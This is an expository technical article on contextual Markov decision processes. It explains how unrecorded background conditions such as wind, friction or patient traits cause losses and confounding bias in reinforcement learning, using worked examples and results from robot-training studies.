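# Contextual Markov decision processes and the bias from an unobserved context

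## Background: sequential decisions, policies and hidden causes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. The model grew out of operations research in the 1950s. Ecologists, economists and medical researchers use it today, and it is the standard framework for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to behave. A contextual Markov decision process is a family of MDPs that differ in some background condition, such as the wind around a robot or the frailty of a patient. People who collect data often don't record that condition, and a learner that relies on the data can then make errors that more data will not correct. Explaining these errors requires some theory of sequential decisions and some causal inference, which distinguishes the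 effects of an action from things that merely tend to occur with it.

### Markov decision processes

At each time step, the agent observes the current state $s$ and chooses an action $a$. The world moves to a new state $s'$ with transition probability $P(s'|s,a)$, and the agent receives a reward $r$, a number whose average is $R(s,a)$. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of a strip of three squares with an exit at either end, where the agent can move up or down. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the lower exit and 0 otherwise.

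A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent wants the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards with later ones scaled down:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. It can be interpreted as a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the interaction ends at the next step. Discounting favors earlier rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Many problems come in episodes, which are separate runs that each start afresh. If every episode lasts a known number of steps, that number is the horizon, and discounting is optional because the sum of rewards is finite without it.

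The word "Markov" refers to an assumption. Once the current state and action are known, the earlier history $h$, meaning all the states and actions that came before, adds nothing to a prediction of the next state:

$$P(s'|s,a,h) = P(s'|s,a)$$

Whether this Markov property holds depends a good deal on what the modeller includes in the state. For a moving robot, position alone is not enough, because the next position also depends on speed. Adding speed to the state restores the property. In principle, enlarging the state can always do this, but an agent can only act on the enlarged state if it can observe the new part.

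### Values, planning and learning

Two functions measure how good a policy is. The state value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from starting in state $s$ and following $\pi$. The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ only afterwards. The best achievable values, $V^*$ and $Q^*$, satisfy a recursive relation known as Bellman's equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

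$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The optimal value of a state is thus the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to. Given $Q^*$, an optimal policy is to take the action with the highest $Q^*(s,a)$ in each state.

When the transition probabilities and rewards are known, finding that policy is a planning problem, and value iteration solves it. The method starts from a guess at the values, such as zero everywhere. Each sweep puts the current guess into the right-hand side of Bellman's equation to get a better one. On Murphy's strip with $\gamma = 0.9$, the first sweep gives the lowest square a value of 1, because the rewarded exit is one step away. The second sweep gives the middle square 0.9 and the third gives the top square 0.81, after which the values stop changing. Each sweep multiplies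 the largest error in the values by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to $V^*$ from any starting point.

Q-learning handles the case where nobody has supplied the probabilities. The learner keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ and corrects one entry after each step, using the state it was in, the action, the reward and the state that followed:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\Big[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \Big]$$

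The bracket is the difference between the new estimate from the step and the current table entry, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how much of that difference to close. In Murphy's trace of the strip, with $\eta = 1$, the agent reaches the exit by chance in its first episode, and the entry for moving down from the lowest square becomes 1. In the second episode the middle square gets an entry of 0.9, and in the third the top square gets 0.81. To keep discovering things, the agent has to try actions that look inferior, so it commonly takes a random action with some small probability. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate falls at a suitable pace, the table converges to $Q^*$.

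As Murphy notes, Q-learning can use steps from any source, including the logs of an existing system, so the learner need not have chosen the actions itself. However, the reward and next state in a logged step must follow the same probabilities, given $s$ and $a$, as they would if the learner had taken that action. This condition holds in an MDP whose state is fully recorded, but it may fail when the recorded state omits something relevant.

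### When part of the state is out of sight

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state. The hidden state $w$ changes according to $P(w'|w,a)$, as before, and the agent receives an observation $o$ with probability $P(o|w)$. For example, a robot whose camera shows a door may be in front of any of a dozen doors, and the right action can depend on which door it is.

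In an ordinary MDP the agent loses nothing by forgetting the past, but in a POMDP the best policy generally depends on the whole history of observations and actions. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple example of a two-stage medical treatment. The treatment succeeds only if the second-stage choice is the opposite of a binary sign that the patient showed at the first stage. The sign is equally likely to take either value, so a doctor who looks only at the patient's present condition succeeds half the time, while one who remembers the sign can always succeed.

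An agent that knows the probabilities can compress its history into a belief state, $b(w)$, the probability of each hidden state given everything seen so far. After an action $a$ and a new observation $o'$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(w') \propto P(o'|w') \sum_w P(w'|w,a)\, b(w)$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each hidden state before the new observation is taken into account, and the factor in front of it raises the weight of the states that make that observation likely. Rewards, if the agent can see them, are also evidence about the hidden state. The belief state contains everything an optimal policy needs from the past, so in theory one can treat the belief as the state and plan as in any MDP. In practice, exact solutions are feasible only for small problems. Engineers usually give the policy the last few observations instead, or use a recurrent neural network,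 which updates a summary of the past at each step.

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) point out in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* that contextual MDPs are a special case of this model, since their hidden part stays constant. Partial observability by itself makes a problem harder but does not cause systematic error, because an agent can still form correct expectations about the results of its own actions, averaged over whatever it cannot see. Systematic error requires a further condition, which concerns how the actions in the data were chosen.

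### Seeing an action and imposing it

Suppose a table of past decisions lists actions and rewards. The conditional distribution $P(r|a)$ describes the rewards in the rows where the action was $a$. A decision-maker wants to know the rewards that would follow if someone set the action to $a$ in every case, regardless of what would otherwise have happened. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation $P(r|do(a))$ for this distribution. Its average, $E[r|do(a)]$, is what Zhang and Zavlanos (2020) mean by the causal effect of the action in *Transfer Reinforcement Learning under Unobserved Contextual Information*, where they apply it state by state.

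*Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* uses stained fingers to illustrate the difference between observing something and changing it. People with yellowed fingers are more likely than others to have lung cancer, because smoking causes both. A doctor who notices the stain is right to treat it as a warning, but scrubbing it off does not lower the risk of cancer.

Smoking in this story is a confounder, a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome. In a table of decisions, the action takes the place of the stain. The circumstances that led someone to choose an action may also have affected the reward, in which case the association between action and reward mixes the effect of the action with the effect of the circumstances. If the table includes the circumstances, an analyst can separate the two effects by comparing decisions made under the same circumstances.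 Otherwise the confounder is unobserved, and $P(r|a)$ may equal $P(r|do(a))$ or differ from it so much that a different action looks best. The size of the error depends on how strongly the hidden variable influenced the choice of action, and a later section gives the formula.

Causal diagrams show what $do$ means. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. A hidden confounder has one arrow to the action and another to the reward. *Causality, mediation and time* describes an intervention as surgery on this diagram that deletes every arrow into the action and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. The hidden variable then still affects the reward but no longer affects the action.

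Randomisation performs this surgery in the physical world. If a coin flip decides who gets a drug, both groups contain the same proportions of frail and robust patients, apart from chance differences that shrink as the trial grows. The assignment doesn't depend on frailty or any other patient characteristic, so the same is true of confounders nobody has thought of. A researcher running a randomised trial can therefore use the observed $P(r|a)$ in place of $P(r|do(a))$, as *A Causal Framework for Making Individualized Treatment Decisions in Oncology* explains for a cancer drug. This substitution assumes that patients take the treatment they were assigned. If the frailest patients stop taking the drug and the analyst groups patients by what they actually took, frailty confounds the comparison again.

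### Acting oneself and learning from records

A learner that chooses its own actions, often called an online learner, is in much the same position as the researcher with the coin, though it need not act at random. If it picks each action from the visible state alone, then among cases with the same visible state its choices cannot track anything hidden, so the rewards it collects there are those of imposed actions. Textbook treatments of MDPs take this point of view, which is why, according to *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they generally assume from the start that there is no confounding.

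However, each trial wears out a robot or puts a patient at risk, and Q-learning from scratch can need a great many trials. This makes it appealing to learn from existing records of decisions made by a demonstrator, such as a human operator, a doctor, or an earlier control system. Demonstrators often see more than the record contains. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) considers data from agents with better sensors, in a more controlled setting than the learner will face. In other cases, as *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) observes, recording every relevant factor is too expensive or impossible. Standard methods for learning from records assume that there is no unmeasured confounder, meaning that the demonstrator's choices depended only on things in the record and on independent noise.

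An inventory problem from Bareinboim and colleagues shows what can happen when that assumption fails. A shop's stock is either full or empty, and each day a manager decides whether to order goods. A hidden factor, which takes a fresh value each day, influences both the decision and that day's profit. In the manager's records, every combination of stock level and decision earns the same average profit, 0.1 a day, so ordering appears to make no difference. But an agent that ignores the hidden factor and follows a fixed rule based on the stock level earns 0.82 a day with the right rule and 0.18 with the opposite one. Even the wrong rule earns more than the manager, whose choices vary with the hidden factor in the most damaging way possible.

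The manager's records satisfy the Markov property, so they look like data from an ordinary MDP, and a shop in which orders had no effect on profit could produce exactly the same profit figures. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that for any confounded MDP of this type, there is another that yields the same recorded transition probabilities and average rewards but responds differently when an agent imposes its actions. To tell the two apart, a learner needs something beyond the records, such as knowledge of how the demonstrator chose actions or the chance to try some actions itself.

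## The definition of a contextual Markov decision process

Hallak and colleagues define a contextual MDP as a tuple $(\mathcal{C}, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{M})$. The first three elements are the sets of possible contexts, states and actions. The last, $\mathcal{M}$, is a function that assigns an ordinary MDP to every context $u$:

$$\mathcal{M}(u) = \big(\mathcal{S},\ \mathcal{A},\ P^u(s'|s,a),\ R^u(s,a),\ \rho_0^u(s)\big)$$

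The transition probabilities, the rewards and the distribution $\rho_0^u$ of the starting state have superscripts because they may differ between contexts. In the original definition, the reward depends only on the state, but later authors usually let it depend on the action too. A contextual MDP is thus a set of MDPs over the same states and actions, one for each context.

Hallak and colleagues had in mind background variables that stay constant during a series of measurements. For example, age and gender influence how a diabetic patient's blood sugar changes over time, and location influences humidity readings. Their main example is a website whose operators want to choose pages and advertisements for a visitor they know nothing about.

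The usual remedy for a state that lacks relevant information is to enlarge it, which here would mean treating the pair $(s,u)$ as the state. Hallak and colleagues argue against this. Since $u$ never changes during an episode, the probability of moving from $(s,u)$ to $(s',u')$ is zero whenever $u$ and $u'$ differ, so the enlarged process splits into separate chains, one per context. With 100 states and 5 contexts, the enlarged process has 500 states. Its transition table for a single action has 250,000 entries, of which 200,000 must be zero, while five separate tables of 10,000 entries hold the same information. Hallak and colleagues also argue that putting static features into the state makes it harder to generalise. The enlarged process is still a valid model, however, and is useful for comparing contextual MDPs with POMDPs.

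### Who or what picks the context

In the original set-up, the environment picks a context at the start of each episode "in a random, adversarial or any other fashion". Hallak and colleagues assume no probability distribution over contexts and list this as one difference between their model and a POMDP.

Most later authors assume a distribution over contexts. Zhang and Zavlanos include a distribution $\rho(u)$ in the definition. The environment draws $u$ from $\rho$ when an episode begins and keeps it until the episode ends. *Sample Complexity Characterization for Linear Contextual MDPs* (2024) does the same. In *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution*, Ren, Sootla and colleagues (2022) attribute a stationary context distribution to the 2015 definition, which does not include one.

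The distribution $\rho(u)$ matters because it lets us judge a policy by its average return across contexts and look for the policy with the highest average. Without it, we need another criterion. Hallak and colleagues measure regret, the total shortfall compared with an agent that knows the context in every episode. For episodes too short to reveal the context, they suggest aiming for the best result in the worst context. We take $\rho(u)$ as given from here on.

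### Variants of the model

The set of contexts can be finite or continuous. Hallak and colleagues analyse a small, known number of contexts. Koprulu and Topcu (2023), in *Reward-Machine-Guided, Self-Paced Reinforcement Learning*, use vectors of real numbers. In their running example, an agent has to pass through two doors, and the context is the doors' positions. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) allows contexts from a Banach space, which can have infinitely many dimensions, so a context could be a function, such as the height profile of a landscape.

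A context need not affect both the transitions and the rewards. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent on an empty grid whose goal may lie to its left or right. The goal's position affects which moves earn a reward but not where a move takes the agent. In physical tasks, the context usually affects the transitions but not the rewards. Benjamins and colleagues built CARL, a library of simulated tasks with 145 adjustable context features, such as gravity, friction and mass. Of these features, 99% influence the transitions and only 4% influence the rewards.

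A model in which the context affects only the transitions already had a name before 2015. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) describes an agent that swings bats of different weights and lengths. The reward function is fixed, but a few unobserved numbers determine how the bat moves. These numbers are drawn from a prior distribution when the agent picks up a new bat, and they don't change during the swing. The agent knows when it has a new bat. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs: Transferable Model-based RL in a Handful of Trials* (2020) extends the model to hidden parameters that also affect the rewards, which removes most of the difference from a contextual MDP with a hidden context.

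Some authors also let the context change within an episode. Ren and colleagues have it switch abruptly according to a Markov chain, as when the weather changes during a car journey or one of a drone's actuators fails. In *Ada-Diffuser* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the latent context likewise depends on its previous value. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025), the next context has the distribution $P(u_{t+1}|s_t,u_t,a_t)$, so the agent's actions can also affect it. Such a context is hard to distinguish from the hidden part of the state in a POMDP. The hidden factor in the shop's inventory problem, by contrast, is new every day, so yesterday's events give no information about today's value.

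Most of the literature assumes that the context is constant throughout an episode. This is often a reasonable approximation when the context changes slowly. For example, as Benjamins and colleagues point out, friction in a robot's joints increases as they wear, but it hardly changes during one task.

### Related models and confusing names

A contextual MDP with an unobserved context is a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair $(s,u)$ and whose observation is $s$. It has two features that a general POMDP lacks. The hidden part $u$ is constant, and once $u$ is known, the problem is an ordinary MDP, which an agent could learn to solve on its own. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris point out the second feature for their own model.

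Hallak and colleagues also compare contextual MDPs with robust MDPs, in which a planner guards against the worst transition probabilities within some range. Efficient methods for robust MDPs assume that the probabilities can vary independently for each state and action. In a contextual MDP, a single choice of $u$ sets all of them. This makes worst-case planning much harder, but it also means an agent can learn something about other states from what it sees in one.

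The same model goes by several names. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, define a latent MDP as a set of $M$ MDPs with common states and actions. At the start of each episode, one of them is drawn with fixed probabilities, and the agent doesn't observe which. This is a contextual MDP with finitely many hidden contexts and a distribution over them. Kwon and colleagues note that others have called it a hidden-model MDP, a multi-modal MDP, a concurrent MDP or multitask reinforcement learning. Steimle, Kaufman and Denton (2021), in *Multi-model Markov decision processes*, use much the same structure for medical decisions in which competing data sources imply different rewards and transition probabilities, and the unknown context is which source to believe.

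A "contextual decision process" differs from a contextual Markov decision process. In *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016) use "context" for whatever the agent bases its action on at a given step, such as the current state, the last four frames of a video game, or the entire history. The agent can see this context, which changes from step to step. Jiang and colleagues distinguish it from Hallak's context, which is a piece of static information. Kwon and colleagues, however, apply the term "contextual decision process" to problems where the agent receives the context as side information when the episode begins.

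*Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) nearly reverses this usage, applying "contexts" to the observations that a hidden state emits. The abbreviation CMDP is also ambiguous, since it can stand for constrained MDPs and confounded MDPs as well. Before relying on any result in this area, it is worth checking whether the context is visible and how often it changes.

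### When the agent can see the context

*Self Paced Gaussian Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the literature into problems with finitely many observable contexts, a continuum of observable contexts, and unobserved contexts. If the contexts are observable and few, there is little new to solve because, as Hallak and colleagues note, one can learn a separate model for each.

This stops working when there are so many contexts that the agent rarely meets the same one twice and has to generalise from the contexts it has met to new ones. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* addresses this problem. Koprulu and Topcu work on a related one, the order in which an agent should practise on different contexts to learn quickly. An agent may fail at such tasks because it has too little data or a poor method of generalising, but nothing that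 affects the outcome is hidden from it.

### Three kinds of policy

Let $J_u(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in an episode with context $u$. The expected return an agent can achieve depends on the information its policy may use.

A context-aware policy $\pi(a|s,u)$ chooses actions from the state and the context. It can use the optimal policy of whichever MDP it is in, so its best average return is

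$$J_{\text{aware}} = E_{u\sim\rho}\Big[\max_\pi J_u(\pi)\Big]$$

Zhang and Zavlanos seek a policy that maximises the return in every context, while Koprulu and Topcu seek one that maximises the average return over contexts. The two goals coincide for context-aware policies, which can treat each context separately.

A context-blind policy $\pi(a|s)$ chooses actions from the current state alone. It has to commit to the same rule in every context, so the maximum moves outside the average:

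$$J_{\text{blind}} = \max_{\pi(a|s)} E_{u\sim\rho}\big[J_u(\pi)\big]$$

Benjamins and colleagues show when this commitment does harm. Either some context-blind policy is optimal in every context, or there is at least one state, which they call a conflict state, where different contexts require different actions. In their example, action $a_0$ normally leads to a state with a reward of 10. In a second context, it leads to a state with a reward of 1, and in a third, it leads to the same state as it normally does, but the reward there is only 1. A policy that depends only on the current state can't adapt to either change. So a policy that is optimal in every context is guaranteed to exist only if the policy can depend on the context.

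The exception is when the context can be inferred from the state. If icy roads look different from dry ones, a policy based on the camera image can brake correctly on both without a label for the road. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that many agents succeed this way, but they don't consider it reliable.

A history-dependent policy $\pi(a|h,s)$ doesn't see the context either, but it uses everything the agent has observed so far in the episode, here including the rewards. Its objective is the same average as for a context-blind policy, with a larger set of policies to choose from:

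$$J_{\text{hist}} = \max_{\pi(a|h,s)} E_{u\sim\rho}\big[J_u(\pi)\big]$$

The belief state here consists of the current state, which the agent can see, and a probability for each context. After $t$ steps, the probability of $u$ is

$$b_t(u) \propto \rho(u)\,\rho_0^u(s_0) \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} P^u(s_{i+1}, r_i \,|\, s_i, a_i)$$

where $P^u(s_{i+1}, r_i|s_i,a_i)$ is the joint probability of the next state and the reward. The probabilities with which the agent chose its own actions don't appear. Those choices depended only on things the agent had already observed, so they contribute the same factor for every $u$, and the factor cancels.

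The formula is a product, so the order of the steps makes no difference. Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) use this property in *MATE* to design a neural network. Agents with memory usually use transformers or recurrent networks, which process the steps in sequence. The *MATE* network instead encodes each step separately and adds up the results. Hwang and colleagues prove that such a sum can hold enough information for the optimal policy. In their tests, the network did about as well as the standard ones on simulated walking and running, and better on a set of ten robot-arm tasks. The argument relies on a constant context. If the context can drift, recent steps are better evidence of its present value than old ones, so order matters.

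Every context-blind policy is also a history-dependent policy that happens to ignore the past, and no policy can beat the optimal one for the context at hand. Hence

$$J_{\text{blind}} \le J_{\text{hist}} \le J_{\text{aware}}$$

### The two-lever example

A small example shows how far apart these values can be. An agent chooses between two levers, A and B, ten times per episode. The problem has one state and no discounting. The context is A or B with equal probability and stays the same for the whole episode. Pulling the lever that matches the context gives a reward of 1, and pulling the other gives 0.

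A context-aware agent pulls the right lever every time and earns 10.

The state never changes, so it gives a context-blind policy no information about the context. If the policy pulls A with probability $p$, its expected reward per pull is $\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12(1-p) = \tfrac12$, so it earns 5 on average over the episode for any $p$. A policy that always pulls A earns 10 in half of all episodes and 0 in the other half, and mixing the levers reduces this variation without raising the average.

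A history-dependent agent does no better on its first pull, which pays $\tfrac12$ on average, but the result reveals the context. If A pays, the context is A, and if it doesn't, the context is B. The agent then pulls the right lever nine times, for an expected total of $\tfrac12 + 9 = 9.5$. No policy that can't observe the context can do better, because it can't improve the odds of the first pull and the remaining pulls already pay the maximum.

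| Best policy of each kind | What it uses | Expected return | Loss compared with seeing the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware | State and context | 10 | 0 |
| History-dependent | State, earlier pulls and their rewards | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Context-blind | State only | 5 | 5 |

A history-dependent policy can infer the context only if the agent sees its rewards. If the rewards stayed hidden until after the tenth pull, the history would contain no evidence about the context, and the policy would also earn 5. With 100 pulls instead of ten, the three values would be 100, 99.5 and 50. The agent with a memory loses half a point on average however long the episode is, while the context-blind agent's loss grows with every pull.

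Kwon and colleagues bound how much memory can increase the return. With $M$ equally likely contexts and no negative rewards, the best context-blind policy earns at least $1/M$ of what the best history-dependent policy earns. This is because an agent can always follow the optimal policy for the context that offers the highest return, which needs no memory. The actual context is that one with probability $1/M$, and the return is then at least the average of the optimal returns over all contexts. The same argument works for a comparison with context-aware policies. In the two-lever example, 5 is half of 10, which is the largest proportional loss possible with two equally likely contexts.

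### The cost of blindness and bias

The loss from not observing the context is the value of the best policy that has the context minus the value of the best policy that lacks it. In the two-lever example, the loss is 5 for an agent without memory and 0.5 for an agent with memory. Benjamins and colleagues measure the shortfall of any given policy in this way and call it the optimality gap. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) uses a ratio instead, because a difference depends on the scale of the rewards. In the example, the ratio is 0.5 without memory and 0.95 with it.

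More data would not remove the loss that comes from not observing the context. The agent in the lever calculations knows all the probabilities and still loses half a point per episode, or 500 points over 1,000 episodes. Hallak and colleagues make the same observation about their measure of regret. Each new episode brings some loss until the agent has identified the context, so the total grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

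An agent that can't observe the context may also lose no reward, even when the context strongly influences what happens. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris tested their method on a cart that has to balance poles of different masses and lengths. Their method inferred the hidden parameters and predicted changes in the pole's angular velocity with about a sixth of the mean squared error of a model that lumped all the poles together. Yet the right action was the same for every pole, since the cart should move left if the pole is falling to the left, whatever its mass or length.

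Bias is an error in a learner's estimates or policy that remains with unlimited data of the same kind. Suppose a learner ends up with policy $\hat\pi$ when the best it could have done with the information available to it is $J^*$, which is either $J_{\text{blind}}$ or $J_{\text{hist}}$. With $J(\hat\pi)$ for the average return of $\hat\pi$ over contexts, its total loss splits into two parts:

$$J_{\text{aware}} - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{\big(J_{\text{aware}} - J^*\big)}_{\text{cost of blindness}} + \underbrace{\big(J^* - J(\hat\pi)\big)}_{\text{avoidable loss}}$$

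The avoidable loss may come from too little data or training, and more of either will then reduce it. Any avoidable loss that remains is due to bias. In the shop, a learner cannot tell from the manager's records which of two opposite ordering rules is right, and it loses 0.64 a day if it settles on the wrong one. Better estimates would prevent this loss even if the hidden factor stayed hidden.

It is not always clear which kind of loss an experiment has measured. Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent that received no context information on a simulated pendulum with standard settings. They then changed one setting at a time, to between 0.1 and 2.2 times its usual value. The agent handled different starting angles and speeds but did badly under several changes to gravity or to the length of the pendulum. Part of that failure may be because the agent could not observe the context. But it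 was trained in only one context, so a context-blind policy trained on the full range might have done better.

Bias can also leave a policy's value unchanged. Every context-blind policy earns a reward of 5 on the two levers, so estimation errors cannot make such a policy worse. A learner that uses data from someone else's pulls may still estimate each lever's reward incorrectly.

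## Why robots and patients have contexts that go unrecorded

The two-lever example assumes that the context is hidden. In practice there is a reason it is hidden, and Zhang and Zavlanos give one from robotics and one from medicine. A robot may lack the sensors of the robot it learns from, and a patient's profile may have to stay confidential. The reason matters because recorded decisions can mislead the learner if the demonstrator could see the context.

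### What changes a robot's motion

A drone given the same motor commands in still air and in a strong wind ends up in different places. In a contextual MDP, wind alters the transition probabilities $P^u(s'|s,a)$ but not the reward, because the drone must still follow its route. The force on the drone grows roughly with the square of the wind's speed relative to the drone, so it is negligible at 3 metres per second and dominant at 12. Small drones rarely carry airflow sensors. As Al Tasim and Sun (2026) explain in *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor*, these sensors add weight, cost and calibration work.

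Friction and payload also affect the transitions. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* describes a legged robot that has learned to walk on a tiled floor. Its feet grip differently on asphalt, and it needs more force to lift its legs when it carries cargo. The person who loaded the robot may know the cargo's weight, but friction is harder to determine, even in a laboratory.

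Zhang and Zavlanos also list lighting among the conditions that affect a robot's motion. Lighting affects motion indirectly, by changing the camera images. A robot that navigates by camera may misjudge its position in poor light and carry out a command such as "go to the door" differently.

In a simulator, the programmer sets all of these conditions as numbers. The simulator can also provide values that a real robot cannot measure directly, such as the exact friction coefficient of the floor or the speed of every object in the room. Much of modern robot training consists of using these numbers in simulation and then doing without them on the real robot.

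### What a robot loses without the parameters

Researchers can measure the loss by training two policies in the same simulator and giving the physical parameters to only one of them. Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* with a robot arm that pushes a box to a target on a table. Every policy receives the position of the arm's tool, the position and angle of the box, and the previous command. The context is the box's mass, from 0.1 to 1 kilogram, and its friction coefficients against the table and against the tool. In a second version of the task, the box's centre of mass also varies, by up to 4 centimetres either side of the middle. Each policy was trained for a million steps on 400 contexts and tested in simulation on 50 new ones. An attempt succeeded if the box came within 3 centimetres of the target.

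A third type of policy is history-dependent because it estimates the context from movements earlier in the same episode. Iannotta and colleagues trained the estimator in several ways. The table gives the version that earned the highest rewards, in which the estimator learned by helping to predict the next state. On the real arm, each policy made 60 attempts, five for each combination of three table surfaces and four boxes. The figures are average success rates over three training runs.

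| Policy | Mass and friction vary: simulation | Mass and friction vary: real arm | Centre of mass varies too: simulation | Centre of mass varies too: real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware | 97% | – | 95% | – |
| Context-blind | 93% | 69% | 68% | 32% |
| Estimates the context | 99% | 78% | 78% | 48% |

When only mass and friction vary, the context-blind policy nearly keeps up in simulation, presumably because much the same pushes work for light and heavy boxes and the arm can correct small errors. When the centre of mass varies, the policy falls 27 points behind. A push that moves a balanced box straight ahead will turn a lopsided one, and the direction of the turn depends on which side is heavier, so boxes that look identical need different pushes.

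The real arm has no context-aware result because nobody could supply the true friction coefficients. All the policies did worse on hardware than in simulation. The hidden context is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since the context-blind policy lacked the same information in simulation. Some of the drop probably comes from differences between the simulator and the real arm that the varied parameters don't cover.

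An earlier experiment with a simulated four-legged robot produced a similar ranking. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) varied friction, payload, motor strength and other parameters. A policy given the true parameters succeeded in 76.2% of runs, one that inferred what it needed from the last half second of motion in 73.5%, and a context-blind one in 62.4%. Such inference is possible because the load and the ground affect how a joint's actual movement differs from the commanded one. The parameters also changed during a run, on average once every 100 steps, so the inferring policy had to keep updating its estimate.

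The policy that reached 73.5% uses eight estimated numbers instead of direct estimates of friction or payload. During training, one network compresses 17 parameters into these eight numbers, which help to choose actions, and a second network learns to estimate them from the robot's motion. When Kumar and colleagues had a network estimate the parameters directly, success fell to 56.5%, below the context-blind policy. They point out that different parameters can have identical effects on the motion. When they do, the history can't be used to tell them apart, and the policy can work without distinguishing them. Iannotta and colleagues found that, with a varying centre of mass, an estimator trained on the true parameter values barely helped the real arm, which succeeded 33% of the time with the estimator and 32% with no estimate.

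Al Tasim and Sun trained a network to estimate the average wind from a drone's motion and motor commands, and gave the estimate to the flight controller. Over 225 simulated flights, the typical distance from the planned route was 0.68 metres with the estimate and 0.99 metres with the estimate set to zero. Because the controller was not retrained for the second test, the comparison shows how much it relies on its wind input, not how much worse a controller trained without that input would fly. Kumar and colleagues' results suggest how large the difference between these two measures can be. Their walking policy succeeded in only 52.1% of runs when they switched off its estimates, ten percentage points fewer than the policy that had never had any.

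Even a good estimate may not help in mild conditions. When Al Tasim and Sun's drone climbed through light winds of 3 metres per second, using the wind estimate slightly increased its horizontal tracking error, from 0.40 metres to 0.41.

### Training across randomised physics

Engineers seldom know in advance which friction or payload a robot will meet. Domain randomisation is the standard response. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws a new set of physical parameters, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then runs as usual. This is a contextual MDP in which the engineer chooses the distribution $\rho(u)$. According to *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), the action values that the learner ends up with approximate an average over contexts:

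$$Q(s,a) \approx E_{u\sim\rho}\big[Q^u_\pi(s,a)\big]$$

A learner trained this way picks its own actions without sight of the context, so it avoids the bias that recorded decisions can cause.

In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained with fixed physics and no noise survived 95% of its simulated runs at one difficulty level, about the same as two policies trained with randomisation (91% and 94%). On the physical bicycle, policies trained without randomisation caused strong vibrations, and the robot fell over at once. The simulated test did not reveal this problem because it used the same fixed physics as the training.

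The choice of $\rho(u)$ is a guess about the world, and a poor guess leads to context shift. *Physical AI* (2026), a review, points out that a range that includes the true value is of little use if the simulator almost never draws values near it. But making every range very wide produces policies that are cautious everywhere. Kumar and colleagues saw this in their context-blind walking policy, which they call very conservative. One automated method starts with narrow ranges and widens each when the policy performs well enough.

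*Physical AI* also recommends that the simulator redraw each parameter only as often as it changes in reality, so an object's mass, for example, stays fixed for a whole episode. Parameters that are correlated in reality should also be correlated in the simulator. If it draws a material's appearance and friction independently, a robot with a camera cannot learn that shiny floors tend to be slippery.

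### Teachers that see the simulator's full state

A robot that works from camera images is slow to train by trial and error, because a simulator that renders images typically runs at least ten times slower than one that computes only the physics. Many teams therefore train in two stages. First, a teacher policy learns by reinforcement learning from the simulator's internal state, without images. A student policy then learns to choose the same actions as the teacher from what the real robot's sensors provide.

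Xue, Ben and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot this way in *VIRAL*. The robot walks between two tables, puts down an object, picks up another and turns around. Its teacher received the positions of the objects and tables relative to the robot, the forces on the fingertips, the robot's velocity and the current stage of the task. The student received camera images and readings from the robot's own joints and motion sensors. During the student's training, the simulator varied the lighting, materials, camera position, image quality and sensor delays. The training minimised the squared difference between the teacher's action and the student's, in a mix of situations reached by the teacher and by the student. Including the student's situations teaches it to recover from its own mistakes.

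The student then controlled a real robot without further training and succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive trials. A human operator with more than 1,000 hours of practice on the same robot succeeded every time but took 21.4 seconds per cycle, compared with the student's 20.2. An operator with about an hour of practice succeeded in 73% of attempts.

The teacher's privileged information is broader than a context because it also includes things that change during an episode, such as an object's position. Both kinds of information create the same difficulty for the student, since the teacher may act on something the student cannot work out from its images.

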